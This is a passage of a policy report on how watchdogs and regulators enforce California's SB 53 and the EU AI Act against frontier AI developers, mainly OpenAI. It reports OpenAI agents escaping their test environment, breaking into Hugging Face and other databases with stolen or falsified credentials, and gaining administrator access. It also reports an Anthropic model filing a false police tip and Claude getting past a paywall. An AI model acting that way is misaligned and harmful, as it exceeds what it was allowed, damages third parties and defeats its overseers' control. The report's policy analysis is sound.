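SB 53's good-faith exception applies only to false or misleading statements, and only if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The exception doesn't cover an executive who knows that a test never took place, however plausible the wording, or one who sincerely believes something that a quick check would have disproved.

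Suppose a developer promises to test every model for bioweapons risk. Its transparency report says a contractor tested the latest model. The launch team had good reason to believe this, but the contractor never ran the test. The exception would probably protect the statement, but the developer could still be fined for skipping the test, because the duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, so an honest mistake might cost less than a deliberate one.

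A case begins when lawyers in the attorney general's office decide that some evidence is worth pursuing. They can use an investigative subpoena to demand documents, including the unredacted versions that developers must keep for five years. They can then drop the matter, negotiate a settlement or sue. If they sue, a judge decides whether the developer broke the law and how much it must pay.

A watchdog has no formal role once it has sent in its evidence. SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to respond by a deadline, or at all, and a court is very unlikely to order him to bring a case. If nothing happens, the watchdog can't tell whether its evidence was too weak, the lawyers had more urgent work, or they are still investigating. It therefore has good reason to publish the allegation too, as the Midas Project did both times.

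### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was in effect classifying the model as able to help cause significant harm through hacking.

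According to Nolan, the framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. Blocking requests from criminal hackers wouldn't be enough, because the safeguards are meant to prevent misbehaviour by the model itself. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

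OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it had high cyber risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. The quoted phrase came from the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had used the report to clarify what it meant. It added that the model hadn't shown long-range autonomy.

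For a model with high cyber risk, the two readings of the framework differ in only one case:

| Does the model have long-range autonomy? | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Needs the safeguards | Needs the safeguards |
| No | Needs the safeguards | Doesn't need them |

Therefore, if OpenAI is wrong about either the wording or the model, and it didn't have the safeguards, it broke its framework.

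Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, disagreed with OpenAI about the wording. He had read the relevant documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He also suggested that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous to avoid admitting that it hadn't followed its plan or updated it before the release.

It is also unclear whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure this, and it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the new one lacked the ability. That is a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't be enough to win a case, because the burden would be on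 Bonta to show that the model probably had long-range autonomy.

The framework's wording is probably the state's better argument. If a court agreed with the Midas Project about what the framework meant, OpenAI's sincere belief in its reading wouldn't excuse the missing safeguards. The good-faith exception would matter only if Bonta also accused OpenAI of making a misleading statement, such as telling the public that the model didn't need those safeguards. That statement was probably reasonable if the wording was ambiguous, but the exception might fail if the wording was as clear as Calvin thinks.

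OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by adding the condition about autonomy to its framework before releasing the model, since developers may change their frameworks if they publish and justify the changes. It isn't clear that a sentence in one model's safety report changes the framework, which would still contain the old wording. If courts accept such clarifications, a developer could reinterpret an inconvenient promise on launch day, and watchdogs would have to read every system card to learn what the framework currently means.

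Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of developers. Bonta's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety, but that it couldn't comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second set of allegations, in September, concerned a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published in May. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, identifies it as the policy document that SB 53 requires. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss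 of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each kind of risk and apply particular safeguards at each tier.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave any tiers or had sections that matched the four categories. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

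OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the framework's highest level, which means a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements.

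This is a fairly good answer on cyberattacks, because a "critical" rating is probably more informative to the public than a tier number, and a court might treat the missing number as a technicality. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI can't say it did the same work under another name. The omission also looks bad because OpenAI released Astra only about six weeks after disclosing its role in the Hugging Face break-in.

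OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally and not published them. In that case, it might have kept the promise in its framework, but its transparency reports would be incomplete, because they must summarise such assessments and their results. If it never assessed loss of control, it seems to have violated its framework.

OpenAI could argue that the Frontier Governance Framework is only a guide to the Preparedness Framework and contains no commitments of its own. That would raise the question of which document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53. Under the Act, a model evading its developer's control is one source of catastrophic risk. If the legally binding framework doesn't cover how to assess this risk, Bonta could ask whether OpenAI has published a compliant framework.

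The allegation is weakest on harmful manipulation. Europe's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess the same four risks, which suggests that OpenAI wrote the framework partly for the EU. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that this part of the framework doesn't bind it in California.

The good-faith exception wouldn't help OpenAI much. It might protect the spokesperson's claim that the company was confident in its compliance. But the Midas Project mainly alleges that an assessment is missing, which a developer can't excuse by showing good faith.

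These allegations are stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex and much easier to check. Anyone can look for the tiers in the framework and the three system cards, without having to judge how autonomous a model is. A state employee could do this in an afternoon, but no state employee has the job of checking new system cards.

As of early December 2026, there is no known public SB 53 case over either set of allegations. Bonta's lawyers may disagree with the Midas Project, or they may have decided to spend their time on the Hugging Face attack instead.

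### The suit over the Hugging Face attack

Bonta had opened an investigation into the break-in by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico story, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He also said he was watching whether the wider industry complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September.

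On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the for-profit company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled its customers and the public about its precautions.

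Bonta calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" and rejects blaming it on "rogue" AI. He says OpenAI removed its usual protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. According to Bonta, it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that the agents had escaped. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, much as David Robinson did when he resigned from OpenAI in October.

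Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI's agents attacked or got into code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases of sensitive health information. He says they also gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

His most striking allegation is that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. By then OpenAI had publicly described only a handful of incidents. No watchdog could have established the total, and SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of these events to Cal OES, since loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted, because an agent that read a web page it shouldn't have and one that broke into a hospital database might each count as one loss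 of control.

Bonta says he still hasn't got the details. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. If this is accurate, much of what the state's lawyers received was already public. But Bonta can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, whereas a watchdog that gets no answer from a developer can do little more than publish that fact.

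OpenAI disputes the claims. It says it has published technical reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. Mills (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* that, on the day Bonta sued, the company also announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. That might be a real improvement, depending on what the evaluators can see and whether they can publish their findings. No court has yet ruled on any of Bonta's allegations.

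### How the suit used outsiders' evidence

Bonta's case depends heavily on information from outsiders. In the figures that Headwaters Wire lists from the complaint, the numbers of agents on the message board and in the attack match the findings of the METR and Redwood Research investigators, and the number of hacking actions matches Hugging Face's count. Bonta also credits "third parties" with identifying some of the later incidents.

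The outsiders who supplied this evidence were a victim and investigators whom OpenAI had let in, whereas the Midas Project works from public documents. If OpenAI had refused to host the investigators, Bonta might have had to subpoena the company to learn how many agents took part. His account of how OpenAI answered his subpoenas suggests that this would have been slow.

In the complaint, Bonta also quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warned of "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The quotation supports his claim that the danger is urgent, but it doesn't describe any particular act by OpenAI, so it isn't the kind of inside evidence that SB 53's whistleblower channel was meant to collect. If an employee sent Bonta something more specific, he would have good reason not to reveal it.

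Bonta also used a watchdog's method, comparing a company's written promise with what it did. According to Headwaters Wire, he alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous, robust monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. The Midas Project found its alleged violations the same way, but Bonta had the advantage of an existing, detailed public record of what went wrong.

### Why he used older laws

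The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) reviews the claims and lists none under SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public about its testing, and that its agents gained access to other people's systems through impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials. He also argues that developing such capable models without matching safeguards is unfair in itself. The nuisance claim is that the break-ins interfered with other people's property and that OpenAI's practices endanger anyone in California with an internet-connected device.

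These laws have some clear advantages over SB 53 in a case like this:

| | A case under SB 53 | Bonta's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Definitions mostly depend on catastrophic risk | No minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Training compute and revenue | The developer must exceed both thresholds | Irrelevant |
| Misleading statements | Good-faith exception | No such exception |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
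| Other remedies | The penalty clause mentions none | Injunction, abatement, restitution and surrender of profits |

The Unfair Competition Law's lack of a good-faith exception may matter a lot. The state can show fraud under that law by proving that a statement was likely to deceive the public, whatever the company believed. OpenAI's leaders may have sincerely believed that their test environment was secure. If that belief was reasonable, it could protect them under SB 53, but it isn't a defence to this claim.

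At $2,500 per violation, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500) if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants. That is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger totals. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. OpenAI's statements about safety reached a very large number of people, so the method of counting could matter more than the maximum penalty per violation.

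The injunction may matter more to outsiders than the money. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the practices he objects to and remove the danger they pose. Vinyas finds this request somewhat vague. A judge could turn it into specific duties that would go well beyond what SB 53 requires, such as regular reports from an independent monitor, but this could take years. Garrett Baker, commenting on Vinyas's post, doubted that the suit would have any effect in time unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues.

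SB 53 might still play a part. A violation of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and the allegation about the Preparedness Framework is very close to an allegation that OpenAI broke its framework. Bonta may have preferred not to make the case depend on SB 53's untested definitions when he could use laws that courts have interpreted for decades. A ruling in his favour would then do little to clarify what SB 53 requires of developers.

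### Other ways to take a developer to court

Civil society groups have also sued under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The groups argue that the companies are building technology they themselves call potentially catastrophic, with no realistic plan to prevent harm.

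In addition to examples about OpenAI, they cite reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that Claude got past a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia. Much of this evidence comes from news stories, which is probably unavoidable because plaintiffs can't issue a subpoena before they sue.

Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, but they can ask for an injunction if they show that the unfair practice caused them to lose money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier for watchdog groups in 2023. It held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that an organisation can qualify if it diverted staff time and other resources to respond to a practice that threatened its existing mission, though money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

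A watchdog might also use a violation of SB 53 as its "unlawful" practice. California courts have sometimes let private parties do this with statutes that give them no right to sue. SB 53 reserves civil penalties for the attorney general but doesn't expressly bar others from seeking an injunction over the same conduct. A developer would argue that the Legislature meant to leave enforcement to the state. It isn't clear which side would win, but a watchdog with evidence as simple as three missing risk assessments would have a better test case than most.

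Other states have sued OpenAI without any frontier AI law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media. Vinyas notes that most of the other states' suits, including ones from Florida and Texas, focus mainly on how OpenAI's rogue agents affect ChatGPT users, while Bonta focuses on the general public and the owners of the systems the agents attacked. Some of the other states also make stronger demands, ranging from compulsory disclosure of incidents to a halt on developing new models until third parties have verified OpenAI's safeguards.

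Bonta also has power over OpenAI that he doesn't have over its competitors, because the company signed an agreement with him in October 2025 as a condition of its corporate restructuring. Shopifreaks describes the agreement as binding and says it included security commitments, such as an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model.

Outsiders monitor this agreement as well. A year after the signing, the *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company on its duties under the agreement and the law. OpenAI had to add one director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. With his appointment, two of the Foundation's 11 directors did not also sit on the for-profit's board. The report card concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but not their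 intent. That is a fair criticism of the arrangement, but Bonta can do little about it because OpenAI did what it had agreed to do.

### What the state could take over from outsiders

California could do more of this checking itself. According to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report on implementing SB 53, policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. It relies on developers to design and disclose their own safety practices, and on government bodies to verify their claims.

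The verification half is still much less developed than the trust half. SB 53 created no inspectors, and Bonta's complaint suggests that even a formal demand for information can produce mostly blog posts. The Carnegie report identifies several choices California must make early, each of which would affect how much work is left for outsiders.

If California asked developers whether the law covers them and published a list of the covered companies, watchdogs would no longer have to guess from estimates of training compute. New York's registration scheme will do part of this from January 2027.

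Another question is how detailed a safety framework should be. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose because OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what triggered a safeguard. If California expected each framework to state its triggers precisely, a watchdog would spend less time interpreting them and have more promises to check. The state would need a new power to make such rules binding, although Bonta could publish his view of what a "compliant document" must contain.

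California also has to decide how to sort the information it receives about incidents. Cal OES needs staff who can recognise when a short report describes something serious and ask the developer follow-up questions. Currently, most of that questioning is done by journalists and by investigators like METR's, who need the developer's permission to see anything internal.

For the longer term, the report calls for stronger evaluation of models and for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. It also says California must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Outsiders can do very little about this last risk by themselves, because the most important evidence would come from models a developer uses internally and hasn't released.

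Few people have the expertise to do all this, and they move between the state and the companies. One member of the report's writing group now works at Cal OES, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, from its advisory group, has gone to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they are not improper. But because the state hires from the same small group as the developers, it may still want outsiders to check its judgement.

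OpenAI has asked for a stronger law. Constantin reported the request on 24 August, about a month after the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, and noted that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed. A stronger law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the company has a commercial reason to prefer it to disclosing more voluntarily. Vinyas argues that if OpenAI stonewalled Bonta's investigation, it is hard to believe its public statements about the importance of transparency are sincere.

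Some useful amendments would be small. California could require every transparency report to list the promises in the developer's framework and explain how the new model met each one. That would have exposed the missing risk tiers and made OpenAI explain them before the release instead of after a watchdog's complaint. California could also require developers to publish changes to a framework before relying on them. Checking whether the explanations were true would still require access to the developer's records, which neither the Midas Project nor anyone else outside the company can demand without a court's help.

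## How complaints and evidence reach the EU AI Office

Europe's AI Office can test a developer's models itself and demand internal records that outsiders in California can't get without a court's help. But it has no formal complaint procedure for watchdogs that find violations of the rules on general-purpose models. Anyone can complain about certain AI products, such as a chatbot that doesn't tell users it's an AI, but only firms and people who build on a model can formally complain that its developer skipped a risk assessment.

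### From a request to a fine

The AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over developers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office uses them on its behalf. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three of them as escalating steps, each backed by fines.

Under Article 91, the AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents and information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company risks a fine for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for failing to answer. The AI Office may be following a similar practice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a developer doesn't answer, the Commission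 can send a second request, and the developer risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one either.

If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Office can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. METR has had far less access than this at Anthropic and OpenAI.

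The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It has to consider whether they share staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one over at least the past 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify an expert, but they could be awkward for groups like METR, whose experience comes largely from working with developers. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

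Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In extreme cases, it can restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. Before giving an order, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers commitments. The Commission can make these legally binding and declare that no further action is needed. Watchdogs have no right to comment on whether the commitments are good enough.

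Article 101 limits fines to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover, which Christoph puts at more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The same limit applies whether a developer breaks the main rules, ignores a request or refuses access to a model, though Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for the last two.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The Commission can use its other powers without opening formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can temporarily keep a model off the market based on a provisional finding that the developer broke the law.

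The Commission has five years from a violation to impose a fine. Each formal request restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. A watchdog that hears nothing back should therefore keep its evidence, because a letter from 2026 might still be useful in a case in 2030.

### Dialogue before formal action

The AI Office prefers to talk with developers before using any of these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the Office's "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, its staff discuss how a developer assesses and reduces systemic risk, and push for improvements. The dialogues began in the year before the Office could enforce anything, and it said they would continue or even intensify after August 2026. It may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't sufficient.

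These dialogues are a sensible way to fix small problems quickly, and developers may be more candid when they aren't preparing for a legal fight. But outsiders can learn very little about them. The Commission has confirmed that they take place but has published no minutes, list of participants or account of what any developer agreed to change.

Suppose a watchdog writes to the AI Office that a developer's safety framework promises a test that its latest system card doesn't mention. The AI Office raises this in a dialogue with the developer, which agrees to run the test. The watchdog may never find out that its letter led to the test. It might conclude that the AI Office ignored the letter, and stop writing to it.

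Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the first formal requests didn't go to every developer because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. A formal request in August was therefore a poor guide to which developers worried the Commission most. Those with the most dangerous models may have been less likely to receive one, because the AI Office was already talking to them.

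### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and dealt with safety and security. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions.

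The safety questions are close to the ones watchdogs try to answer from system cards. The AI Office will presumably get much better answers, but it doesn't have to publish them.

The Commission became more outspoken in September. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents at the Commission's press briefing on 11 September. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. That same day, researchers had revealed that OpenAI agents had also attacked the software repository RubyGems in May. The Commission still hadn't said whether it had sent OpenAI or Anthropic a formal request.

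By mid-October, the AI Office had sent formal requests to two companies whose agents had attacked other organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin (2026) summarises in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the attacks, but it judged the documents insufficient. This is the clearest public example of the AI Office moving from dialogue to its legal powers, and it came about two and a half months after the office gained them.

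Uuk (2026) reported in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The number matters because Bonta says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times. If OpenAI gave the Commission a much lower figure, one of the two regulators would have good reason to ask why.

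On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as replying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

As of 6 December 2026, there is no public record of an Article 92 evaluation, an Article 93 order, a formal proceeding or a fine against any model developer. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September, but apparently with access the companies offered.

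The AI Act's exemption for research may cover the incidents under investigation, since both companies' agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. If they are right, the AI Office could have no violation to punish, even with excellent evidence of what happened.

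Outsiders' evidence seems to have played only an indirect part in these cases. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI had apparently told the Commission first, but either way the information came from the developer or the victim, not from a complaint.

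### Who can complain, and about what

The AI Office has three online channels for outside information, and watchdogs can also try less direct routes.

| Route | Who can use it | Does it cover the duties of model developers? | What the sender can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Anyone | No | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit |
| Downstream provider complaint | Firms and people who build AI systems on a model | Yes | A reference number, and a chance to comment before the Commission closes any proceedings that the complaint led to |
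| Whistleblower Tool | People professionally connected to a developer | Yes | Confirmation and later feedback |
| Complaint to a national authority | Anyone | Only indirectly | Depends on the authority's procedures |
| Qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | Yes, if there is a serious risk | A decision within two weeks of a complete alert |
| Letter or email | Anyone | Yes | Nothing guaranteed |

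The Complaint Tool is for complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these are systems from the same company as the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model developers, so a watchdog cannot use the tool to report them.

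People can therefore use the tool to complain about some violations by a company but not others. Anyone could use it if ChatGPT failed to tell users that they were talking to an AI. But no one could use it if OpenAI released the model behind ChatGPT without assessing whether it could help build a bioweapon, although that violation could be far more dangerous.

Complaints about the second kind have to go through Article 89(2), which gives "downstream providers" a right to complain. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they must fill in and sign a form, explain why they qualify, and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. They can't stay anonymous, but the Commission promises confidentiality. It sets itself no deadline for a decision.

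The limit on who can complain makes some sense for duties such as giving technical information to companies that build on a model, because those companies will usually be the first to notice if the information is missing. It makes much less sense for systemic risk, because a small software company has no particular reason to know whether a developer tested its model for loss of control. A watchdog that reads every system card is much more likely to notice if the developer didn't.

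### Can a watchdog become a downstream provider?

A watchdog might get around this by building a small AI system of its own, because the definitions are broad. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* reproduces them alongside the right to complain. A downstream provider is a provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model. A provider can be a person or organisation that develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge".

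Suppose a nonprofit in Berlin builds a chatbot, under its own name, that answers questions about developers' safety frameworks. The chatbot runs on an OpenAI model that the nonprofit pays to use. The nonprofit easily qualifies so far, because it is an organisation and its chatbot is an AI system that integrates someone else's model.

It is harder to tell whether the nonprofit has placed the chatbot on the market or put it into service. Under the Act, a system is on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", so a free chatbot from a charity might not count. But putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU, and that definition doesn't mention commercial activity. If the nonprofit's staff in Berlin use the chatbot in their research, the nonprofit has a good argument that it qualifies. An American group like the Midas Project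 would have a weaker argument unless someone used its system in the EU.

Article 89(2) doesn't require complainants to show that the violation harmed them or affected their product. The nonprofit could therefore complain about a missing loss-of-control assessment even if its chatbot worked perfectly. The article also doesn't clearly require complainants to build on the model they are complaining about, but doing so would be wise.

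The AI Office might object that a chatbot built a week before the complaint is just a pretext. EU courts don't let people use EU law abusively, and a system that nobody uses would look like an attempt to do so. The objection would be much weaker against a tool with a real purpose and a few months of use. No such case is public, so it's unclear how strict the AI Office would be.

The nonprofit would have little to lose by trying. The Commission says it will tell complainants if they are ineligible, and the AI Office could still investigate the same evidence on its own initiative. The nonprofit would take on some duties as a provider, such as telling the public that its chatbot is an AI. It would also depend on the company it was accusing of breaking the law, which might look for a reason to cut off its access.

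A watchdog could instead give its evidence to an existing company, which would file the complaint. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies in Europe, said in July that Europe had met the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". Some of its members presumably build on OpenAI's models and would qualify without argument over definitions. But a company whose product runs on OpenAI's models has more to lose by complaining than a nonprofit with an experimental chatbot.

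### The scientific panel

The AI Office also takes advice from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can also send one if it thinks a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, which could help the AI Office identify a capable model below the compute threshold. An alert has to be about risk, so evidence that a model kept escaping its test environment might justify one, but a late document alone wouldn't.

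*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the scientific panel sends alerts to the AI Office. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel (at least 31 of its 60 members) must approve it. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter. It has no such deadline for a downstream provider's complaint.

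The panel can also seek information from a developer. If a third of its members agree, the member leading a task can ask the AI Office to send the developer a formal request. The AI Office can refuse, but it has to give reasons. Only that member and two colleagues would see the developer's answer.

A watchdog has no right to ask for an alert, but it can send its evidence to a member of the scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists all the members by name. Several already study developers' conduct, including Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage and METR's Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. If at least three members want one, the chair can also request a hearing at which outsiders give evidence. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. A hearing is probably the most promising formal route for a group that can't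 file a complaint itself, because the group needs to persuade only three experts and the chair.

The rules don't list alerts among the documents the Commission must publish, and members sign a declaration of confidentiality. A watchdog whose evidence led to an alert might therefore not hear about it.

In July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts until it gained its enforcement powers a year later, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But on 3 August 2026, a day after gaining those powers, the Commission said that the panel had "recently held its first meeting", so the plan can't have achieved much. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, but no qualified alert is public.

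### National authorities and letters

Anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products in each EU country, and the authority must take complaints into account in its work (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85*). According to a recital to the Act, these authorities can ask the AI Office to investigate a model's developer (SpringLex, 2024).

This route is indirect because the national authorities mainly supervise AI systems, so a watchdog would have to connect the developer's failure to a product that the authority is responsible for. For example, it might show that a hiring tool unfairly rejects women, and the authority might then need information about the model inside the tool. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, has delayed the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools until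 December 2027. Many countries also weren't ready for complaints. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact.

Watchdogs can still write to the AI Office. The Office can investigate on its own initiative, so a well-documented letter could start a case just as a formal complaint could. Unlike a formal complainant, however, the watchdog gets no reference number and no chance to comment if the Commission drops the case.

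Under the Commission's procedural rules, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for a formal proceeding agrees that the Commission may share them with the developer's side once it has issued its preliminary findings. The Commission protects confidential information and can withhold a document entirely in exceptional circumstances, but a watchdog group with a leaked email should still remove anything that could identify its source before sending it. The group has no matching right to see the developer's documents.

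Civil society has somewhat more influence on general policy than on particular cases. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents business and civil society, met on 16 November and elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two co-chairs. At that meeting, the AI Office updated the Forum on its enforcement work. Groups can also comment on draft procedures. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, for example, comments on rules for AI systems. Neither route lets a watchdog make the AI Office examine a specific violation.

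### Staff and political pressure

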